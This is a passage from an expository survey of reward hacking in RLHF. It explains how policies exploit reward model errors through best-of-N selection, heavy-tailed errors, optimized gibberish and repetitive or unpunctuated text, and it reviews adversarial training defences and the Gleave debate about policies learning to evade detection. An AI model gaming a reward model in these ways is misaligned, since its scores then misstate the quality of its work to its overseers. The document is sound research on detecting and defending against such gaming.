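A low score is a reward model's equivalent of "don't know", and it works much better as a defense. If a reward model gives low scores to any text unlike its training data, an optimizer loses reward whenever it moves towards such text. The model may badly underrate some of these responses, but the optimizer can't exploit those errors to get a high score.

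If E is the set of overvalued responses, E can be empty even if the reward model is inaccurate, because the model only has to avoid scores that are too high. If no overvalued response has positive probability, the base error for E is zero, and the theorem implies nothing about overvalued responses, however strong the concentration of measure. A classifier that must always choose a label cannot avoid errors this way, because any wrong label is an error.

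The total probability of overvalued responses is rarely exactly zero, because a language model usually gives every sequence of tokens some tiny probability. But the theorem weakens as the base error shrinks. If that total is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, Talagrand's bound for 1,000 independent tokens guarantees only that 99% of texts can be turned into an overvalued response by changing at most 485 tokens, almost half of the text.

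The reward model must detect unfamiliar text and score it below familiar text. Lowering every score by the same amount leaves the differences between scores unchanged, and a model that gives every response the same score overvalues all the bad ones relative to the average.

One way to do this is to use a lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that falls as uncertainty grows. Wang and colleagues draw many possible scores for each response and test such a bound as an alternative to the average. One such bound is the average minus the standard deviation. With it, a response with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 3 would get 1, and a response with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5 would get 2.5.

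This protects the model only if its possible scores vary widely on inputs unlike its training data, which isn't guaranteed. Salvatore and colleagues found image networks that assigned more than 90% confidence to their labels for images that look like noise. In a reward model with the same weakness, the possible scores for some gibberish would be high and close together.

Caution also has a drawback, because some unfamiliar answers are good. A correct proof by an unusual method may get a low score because few proofs in the training data resemble it. Marking down good answers can also produce misranked pairs, so a cautious reward model may do worse on a benchmark such as RewardBench 2 even if it is safer to optimize against.

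### Which errors do harm

How much this cost matters depends on how training responds to a wrong score. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied this for policy gradient methods, the usual reinforcement learning algorithms for language models. In the simplest version of their model, training changes the weight of a response y at a rate of

(probability of y) × (score of y − current average score)

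A response therefore gains weight only if it scores above average, and a rare response gains weight slowly even if its score is very high. Shang and colleagues derive five kinds of error from this and a more general analysis.

| Error in the score | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Any response gets a wrong score below the policy's starting average | Usually harmless, unless the response is the best one |
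| A response that the starting policy almost never gives gets a wrong score | Negligible |
| A mediocre response, more likely at the start than the best one, gets a low score | Can speed up improvement |
| A bad response scores higher than the best one | Can make training favor the bad response |
| A bad response, more likely at the start than the best one, scores above average but below the best | Can slow down improvement |

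An error in the scores can help training. In one simulation by Shang and colleagues, the best response deserved a score of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. When the mediocre response started out much more likely than the best one, training on the true scores first moved nearly all the probability to the mediocre response and then stalled. When the mediocre response was wrongly scored −1, training moved the probability directly to the best one. They prove that the delay this error avoids can be arbitrarily long.

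When a cautious reward model marks down good but unfamiliar answers, it usually does little damage as long as the best answer keeps a high score. If the best answer is unfamiliar, training will probably move away from it.

In the result about rare responses, the errors have a negligible effect only if their total starting probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. In the simplest version of the model, this limit falls by a factor of about 22,000 for each unit of time. An overvalued response that is too rare to matter in a short training run may therefore matter in a longer one.

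The proofs concern a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact calculations instead of sampling. Shang and colleagues also trained four small language models, each with 13 different reward models, and used a separate reward model to supply the "true" scores. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a version that doesn't count a misranking as an error if all the rejected responses score below the policy's average. The second measure was usually better at predicting which reward model would improve a language model most, but its correlation with the actual improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

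Only part of the overvalued region therefore does harm, and which part depends on the policy. A response overvalued by 3 points gains no probability if it still scores below average. During training, the average score rises and the probabilities of the responses change, whereas the theorem assumes a fixed error region and a fixed distribution of inputs.

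## What an optimizer needs in place of nearness

The image theorems describe an adversary who starts from one input and may move it only a short distance. A policy in training doesn't have to stay near any particular text, so it can shift probability to any response, including one that shares no words with its usual responses. If developers limit this shift, they usually limit the KL divergence from the reference policy, which measures changes in the probabilities of responses, not differences between their texts.

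The number of tokens a policy changes can be a poor guide to its divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy answers in Welsh 0.1% of the time. A policy that gives only those Welsh answers, in their original proportions, replaces almost every token, but its divergence is only ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. A policy that adds one token to each English answer barely changes the text, but its divergence is about 30 nats if the reference policy would put that token there with a probability of 10⁻¹³.

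### The best of 1,000 responses

The simplest optimizer doesn't train anything. Best-of-N selection draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose 0.1% of the responses to a prompt are overvalued, and these outscore all the others. The chance that 1,000 independent draws include at least one of them is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

Selection therefore returns an overvalued response 63% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a single draw.

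The divergence depends only on how the winner ranks among the reference policy's responses:

1. For any response, let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score lower. For a single draw, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
2. A response wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower. This makes the winner's probability density N · u^(N−1) times that of a single draw.
3. The divergence is the average of ln(N · u^(N−1)) over winners. For a winner, ln u averages −1/N.
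4. The divergence is therefore ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 nats for N = 1,000. If some responses have equal scores, it may be lower.

The calculation uses neither distance nor concentration of measure. If the overvalued responses are the Welsh ones, no English response has an error nearby, and the general theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues does not help. Best-of-1,000 selection still finds a Welsh response 63% of the time.

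An optimizer needs overvalued responses to have some probability under the reference policy and to outscore the other samples. If ordinary scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. An overvalued response that scores less than that usually loses, even if its score is much too high. Responses that score too low also lose, so only errors that raise the score matter here.

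Rarity gives limited protection. An optimizer needs about a million draws to find a region with a probability of one in a million, but the divergence rises only to 12.8 nats. Making the region ten times rarer adds 2.3 nats.

A tight enough limit on divergence does protect the policy. Any policy that gives a share q of its responses from a region with starting probability p has a divergence of at least

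q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

For p = 0.001, a policy limited to a divergence of 1 nat can give overvalued responses at most 22% of the time, and a policy limited to 0.1 nats can do so less than 4% of the time. By the same formula, a policy could give overvalued responses 63% of the time at a divergence of 3.7 nats, so best-of-N selection does not reach such a region with the least possible divergence.

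RLHF usually penalizes divergence instead of setting a fixed limit on it. If the goal is to maximize the average score minus β times the divergence, the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the overvalued 0.1% of responses all score 10 points higher than the others, which all have the same score. The overvalued responses then get 96% of the probability with β = 1, 13% with β = 2, and less than 1% with β = 5.

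### Overrated and still better

Selecting an overvalued response can still improve the output. Suppose each response's score is its true score plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses then scores about 4.6 points above average. On average, half of that lead is error, so the response is overrated by about 2.3 points but is also about 2.3 points better than an average response. If the errors instead have a standard deviation of 3, the highest-scoring response scores about 10 points above average but is only about 1 point better.

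*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, so enormous values are rare but not negligible. The normal distribution is light-tailed. The paper proves that if the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average score as high as you like and a divergence as close to zero as you like.

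For example, suppose the chance of an error above t points is 1/t², for any t above 1. Errors above a million points have a probability of one in a trillion, and their average size is two million. A policy that raises their probability to one in 100,000 gains about 20 points in average score, with a divergence of about 0.00015 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the same divergence could add at most 0.017 points.

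This policy is hardly better than the reference policy, because the two behave the same way in 99,999 cases out of 100,000. Kwa and colleagues call this result "catastrophic Goodhart", after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove that it can happen whenever true scores are light-tailed and errors make the reward model's scores heavy-tailed.

If the errors and the true scores are light-tailed and independent of each other, and true scores have no upper limit, then the best policy's average true score grows without limit as β falls towards zero. Optimization therefore still raises the true score, even though the reward model constantly makes errors. Kwa and colleagues prove similar results, under slightly stronger conditions on the tails, for an optimizer that picks at random among all responses above a threshold score.

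Even the heavy-tailed result does not make failure inevitable. It shows that bad policies with high scores and low divergence exist, but other policies also score well. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. The problem cannot arise if the reward model's scores are bounded. Strictly speaking, any limit on text length bounds them, because a finite set of texts has a highest score. With such a limit, the theorem is relevant only if scores behave like a heavy-tailed distribution over a wide enough range.

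Kwa and colleagues tested whether the scores from two reward models were heavy-tailed. One model has 1.4 billion parameters, and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model with Starling alone. The scores looked light-tailed, except that Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

Sampling rarely produces extreme scores, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored only 2.2. The chat model would produce it with a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, so a policy that gave this response 1% of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and raise the average score by less than 0.03. Best-of-N selection has the same divergence when N is 1.7 million.

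A light-tailed score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also think errors in practice are probably not independent of true scores. For instance, a reward model that overrates long answers makes larger errors on them, and long answers also differ in quality from short ones. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

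### A perfect ranking is not enough

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) sets a much stricter standard than a good outcome on average. It calls a pair of reward functions hackable if one policy has a higher average than another under the first function but a lower average under the second. A reward model is unhackable if raising its average score can never lower the average true score.

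This is stricter than it looks. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with true scores of 0, 1 and 2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1.5 and 2. It ranks every pair correctly. Now compare two policies:

| Policy | Average true score | Average score from the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives the middle response | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Gives the best response 60% of the time and the worst 40% | 1.2 | 1.2 |

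Moving from the second policy to the first raises the average reward model score but lowers the average true reward. The reward model is therefore hackable even though it has no misranked pairs.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is nearly always true when a policy can give responses with any probabilities. The only exceptions are a reward function under which all policies do equally well and one that puts all policies in the correct order. For the responses to a single prompt, the second exception requires the reward model's score to equal the true score multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. No real reward model is likely to be that accurate. Limiting divergence from the reference policy does not help, because the theorem applies to any set of policies that allows small changes in every direction.

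This is a weak inevitability theorem. It shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training would make it or that the harm would be large. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as conservative and suggest that later work study safety under limited optimization.

The result changes when only finitely many policies are possible. Skalse and colleagues prove that any finite set of policies has some unhackable reward function that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true one. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, all equally valuable to its owner. A reward for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which the owner would value more. The proof doesn't help a developer whose reward model isn't one of the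 unhackable functions.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail in that proof. The policies must not all lie on one line, as they would if they mixed the same two responses in different proportions, say 20%, 50% and 80%. Along such a line, the average score can only rise or fall steadily or stay the same. If the true average rises in one direction, a reward model whose average also rises that way is equivalent to the true reward, one whose average falls is hackable, and one whose average stays the same is useless.

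The paper also extends the impossibility result to errors in a world model, a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions. The proof uses small changes to a policy. If some change raises one average and lowers the other, the policies before and after it are an example of hacking. If no such change exists anywhere, the two averages must rank all policies the same way. The result applies even to the set of all policies that are almost as good as the best one, so considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem.

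For world models, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* then relaxes the definition and counts only reversals in which both averages differ by more than a tolerance ε. Safety becomes possible if the world model is accurate enough for how far ahead the system plans. A similar result for reward models follows from simple arithmetic. If every response's score is within ε of its true score, then every policy's average is too, and no reversal can have both averages differ by more than ε. This is hard to achieve because the scores must be accurate for every possible response, including texts that nobody would ever write.

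### A guarantee based on divergence

Developers mostly care whether the trained policy is better than the one they started with, the reference policy. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs when the reward model's scores correlate with true scores on the reference policy's behavior, but a policy optimized for those scores has a lower average true score than the reference policy.

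Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a lower limit on the improvement in true score:

improvement ≥ ρ·m − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − m²)

Here ρ is the correlation under the reference policy, and m is how far the new policy's average score is above the reference policy's, in standard deviations. The chi-squared divergence, χ², also measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ, and it grows very quickly when a policy favors rare responses. The improvement is in standard deviations of the true score.

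The formula applies to best-of-N selection if we treat a whole response as one action. If the correlation ρ is 0.9 and scores follow a normal distribution, the formula guarantees an improvement of 0.72 standard deviations for the best of 4 responses and 0.11 for the best of 50. It guarantees no improvement for the best of 64, although the actual result may be good. A high correlation on ordinary responses therefore guarantees improvement only under mild optimization.

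The guarantee also fails if the new policy does anything the reference policy never does. Liu and colleagues point out that the correlation doesn't limit how low the true reward can be for such behavior.

The table compares these results with the general theorem about images.

| Result | Needs a distance and concentration? | What it needs instead | What it establishes | When failure is not inevitable |
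|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Yes | — | Almost every input is close to an error | Inputs are not spread out enough, or there are no errors |
| Best-of-N calculation | No | Overvalued responses that have some probability and win | How often selection returns one | They are too rare for N draws, or other responses outscore them |
| Skalse and colleagues | No | Policies that can vary freely; scores that are not an exact rescaling of true scores | Some change of policy raises the score and lowers the true score | The set of policies is finite, or only large reversals count |
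| Kwa and colleagues | No | Heavy-tailed scores | Some policy has a very high score, almost no divergence and little or no real improvement | Scores are bounded, or errors are light-tailed and independent of true scores |

### Gibberish with high scores

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an optimizer can move any distance from ordinary language. They trained language models to produce text with high reward scores, with no penalty on divergence, and the setup led to gibberish instead of readable answers. Their main target was the Skywork reward model that had the best average on RewardBench 2. They repeated the test with a second Skywork model, built on Qwen.

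| Text | Average score, Llama-based model | Average score, Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Optimized gibberish, first version | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Optimized gibberish, second version | 43.8 | 14.8 |
| Answers from GPT-5 | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |

Each average for gibberish covers 800 texts, eight for each of 100 prompts. Against the Llama-based model, 97.6% of the texts in the first version and all of those in the second outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The gibberish consisted of repeated fragments, bits of code and words from several languages. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 26-point lead for the gibberish means a judge would choose GPT-5's answer about four times in a trillion.

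The low scores for random tokens show that the reward models overrate particular patterns, not everything unfamiliar. These patterns are very hard to find by chance, but training on the scores was enough to find them.

The image theorems don't predict this result, because they concern errors close to ordinary responses, and optimized gibberish is far from any of those. Such gibberish also has almost no probability under ordinary use, so a reward model could overrate all of it and still have a base error of practically zero. The sequence that Kwa and colleagues found, which was up to 133 tokens long, had a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰, or roughly 10 nats per token.

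Talagrand's bound does apply to the random tokens, because they are independent. If one in a million random 2,048-token sequences scored as highly as the optimized gibberish, then 99% of random sequences would be within 194 token changes of one that did. But nobody has measured that rate, and we can't infer anything about ordinary responses from the distance between pieces of gibberish.

Best-of-N selection wouldn't find this text either, because it would need an impossible number of draws. Reinforcement learning can find it because each round of training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely, so the next round draws from a different distribution.

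A penalty on divergence could outweigh the reward gained from the gibberish. At 10 nats per token, a text of 2,048 tokens has a divergence of about 20,000 nats. Even with β as low as 0.01, the penalty is about 200 points, far more than the 26 points gained. But the actual penalty could be much lower, because the gibberish was repetitive and a language model predicts repetition well. Zhang and colleagues used no penalty, so their results don't show how large it would need to be.

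### Training on adversarial examples

If an optimizer can find responses that a reward model overvalues, developers can run one themselves and add those responses to the reward model's training data. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version of this called Adv-RM, which trains a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores above average and a second reward model scores very low. Such strong disagreement usually means that the response is unusual and bad.

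Human judges confirmed that the target models had preferred the worse response in 100% of the sampled cases for Skywork (27 billion parameters), 83% for the smaller Nemotron (70 billion) and 79% for the larger one (340 billion). The Skywork model overrated responses that repeated the prompt, the smaller Nemotron overrated long texts with nonsense in the middle, and the larger Nemotron overrated responses without punctuation.

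Bukharin and colleagues also tried an attack that swaps words for synonyms, which keeps the response close to the original text. It succeeded in 13% to 20% of cases against the same three models. In a separate test, they used another reward model's score in place of the true score, and counted an attack as successful only if the response scored above average with the target model and far below average with the other. On the test prompts, Adv-RM always succeeded and the synonym attack never did. An optimizer free to write any response was much better at finding serious errors than one that had to stay close to the original.

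To repair a reward model, they added about 1,000 training pairs in which an ordinary response was preferred to an adversarial one, then retrained the model from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

Policies trained on the repaired model also kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on an ordinary reward model. But in the test with the stand-in for the true score, the best policy reached during training was only slightly better, so the main benefit was that the decline came later. The procedure took about three times as much compute as ordinary RLHF, and adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting policy worse.

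The method can't find a response that both reward models overrate. Disagreement between the two models is also only weakly related to quality among ordinary responses, where its correlation with the stand-in for the true score was −0.05, compared with −0.70 on adversarial responses. Some cautious reward models always subtract a penalty for disagreement, which may therefore add noise to training while the policy is still producing ordinary responses.

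Tamber and colleagues compared several kinds of adversarial training. They edited each rejected response until it outscored the chosen response or reached 512 edits. The table compares an ordinary reward model with one trained with four kinds of adversarial training combined. The averages count each failed attack as 512 edits.

| Type of edit | Success, ordinary → adversarially trained | Average edits, ordinary → adversarially trained |
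|---|---|---|
| Simple character and word changes | 93% → 63% | 98 → 276 |
| Token swaps guided by the reward model's internal calculations | 95% → 65% | 94 → 272 |
| Word swaps suggested by a language model | 99% → 97% | 49 → 83 |

The two reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary pairs, at 63.3% and 62.9%, but the number of edits nearly tripled for two of the attacks. If concentration of measure had set the original distances, training could not have increased them this much without reducing the error rate. Much of the weakness therefore came from the model.

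Resistance to one kind of attack often did not carry over to another. For example, training on small changes to the numbers that represent each token did not reliably protect against attacks that inserted an unrelated sentence. Training on inserted sentences cut that attack's success rate from 2.3% to 0.03% and also gave reward models some protection against edits. Training on paraphrases helped very little. Tamber and colleagues stress that no method gave perfect protection against any attack.

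They then trained 8-billion-parameter policies on the different reward models. The policies trained on more robust reward models diverged less from the reference policy, and an AI judge slightly preferred their answers. In one comparison, the judge preferred the policy trained on the robust reward model 46% of the time and the other policy 43%, and the rest were ties.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to look for its own errors. Their method, REFORM, generates responses one token at a time, favoring tokens that lower the score when the response is meant to be good and tokens that raise it when the response is meant to be bad. It does this for 5% of the training pairs, keeps the responses that the reward model misranks, and retrains the model on them.

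Pathmanathan and Huang tested reward models on responses altered with padding, repetition, capital letters and misspellings, using two datasets of preferences about helpful and harmless answers. On average, REFORM reduced the accuracy lost to these changes and maintained accuracy on unchanged responses. It also preserved the quality and diversity of policies' answers under best-of-N selection and two training methods. They do not present it as a complete solution to reward hacking. Part of its effort also goes into good responses that score too low, which an optimizer cannot exploit.

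### Does repeated retraining make robustness matter less?

Adv-RM and REFORM look for errors before the policy finds them. Developers can also wait for the policy to find an error, ask people to judge the new responses, and update the reward model. An exchange about whether this makes a robust reward model unnecessary began with *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a post from the research institute FAR AI co-written by Adam Gleave. The post argues that many AI safety plans rely on helper systems, such as reward models, to train or check a main system. If the helpers are open to attack, the main system may learn to exploit them, and the plans fail.

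A critic replied that ordinary RLHF tolerates such weaknesses well. If the policy exploits an error, people see the bad responses and rate them poorly, and the next reward model no longer rewards them. The reward model has to be right only about the responses the current policy is likely to give, not about every possible text. On this view, poor robustness just means that developers need more human feedback. The critic expected the amount to stay manageable, because larger models had so far learned more from each human judgment and companies have a commercial reason to fix obvious failures.

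Gleave largely agreed about ordinary RLHF with fresh human feedback. At worst, the policy would move from one exploit to the next, which would make it useless but probably not dangerous. But Gleave thought this might require an enormous amount of extra feedback. The amount might grow in proportion to the difficulty of the task if the reward model generalizes from each correction, but exponentially if people have to correct most exploits one by one.

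If a round of retraining cuts the probability of an overvalued response from 0.1% to 0.01%, the chance that best-of-N sampling with 1,000 draws includes one falls from 63% to under 10%. But 10,000 draws bring the chance back to 63%, with 2.3 more nats of KL divergence from the original policy. Retraining keeps up with a policy only if each round removes a large share of the overvalued responses that the policy could reach next.

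The evidence on this is mixed. Two rounds were enough to stop Adv-RM's own attack, which suggests that reward models can generalize from about 1,000 examples. But Tamber and colleagues found that protection often doesn't extend to other kinds of attack, so a policy might switch to a new kind of exploit.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) provide some support for the critic in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They start with a reward function that a person wrote, train a policy on it, and ask for preferences between that policy's behavior and a reference policy's. They then correct the reward function, mainly by lowering rewards that were too high, and repeat. On a set of tasks designed to produce reward hacking, this method needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward function from scratch. However, the tasks were control problems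 such as driving and involved no text.

Gleave had two further objections. People can correct an exploit only if they recognize it, and they may not when an AI system's work is too complex for them to judge. Rewarding bad behavior even for a while might also strengthen some part of the policy that works against its developers, and later corrections might either remove that part or train it to avoid detection. The critic doubted that occasional rewards for exploits would have such lasting effects.

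Gleave also suggested a way to avoid rewarding exploits at all. Developers would train a policy, collect human judgments of its responses, update the reward model, then return the policy to its earlier state and train it again. They would move on only once people approved of the result. This would probably require much more feedback than ordinary RLHF, and Gleave proposed using the extra feedback to measure the burden imposed by a reward model's lack of robustness.
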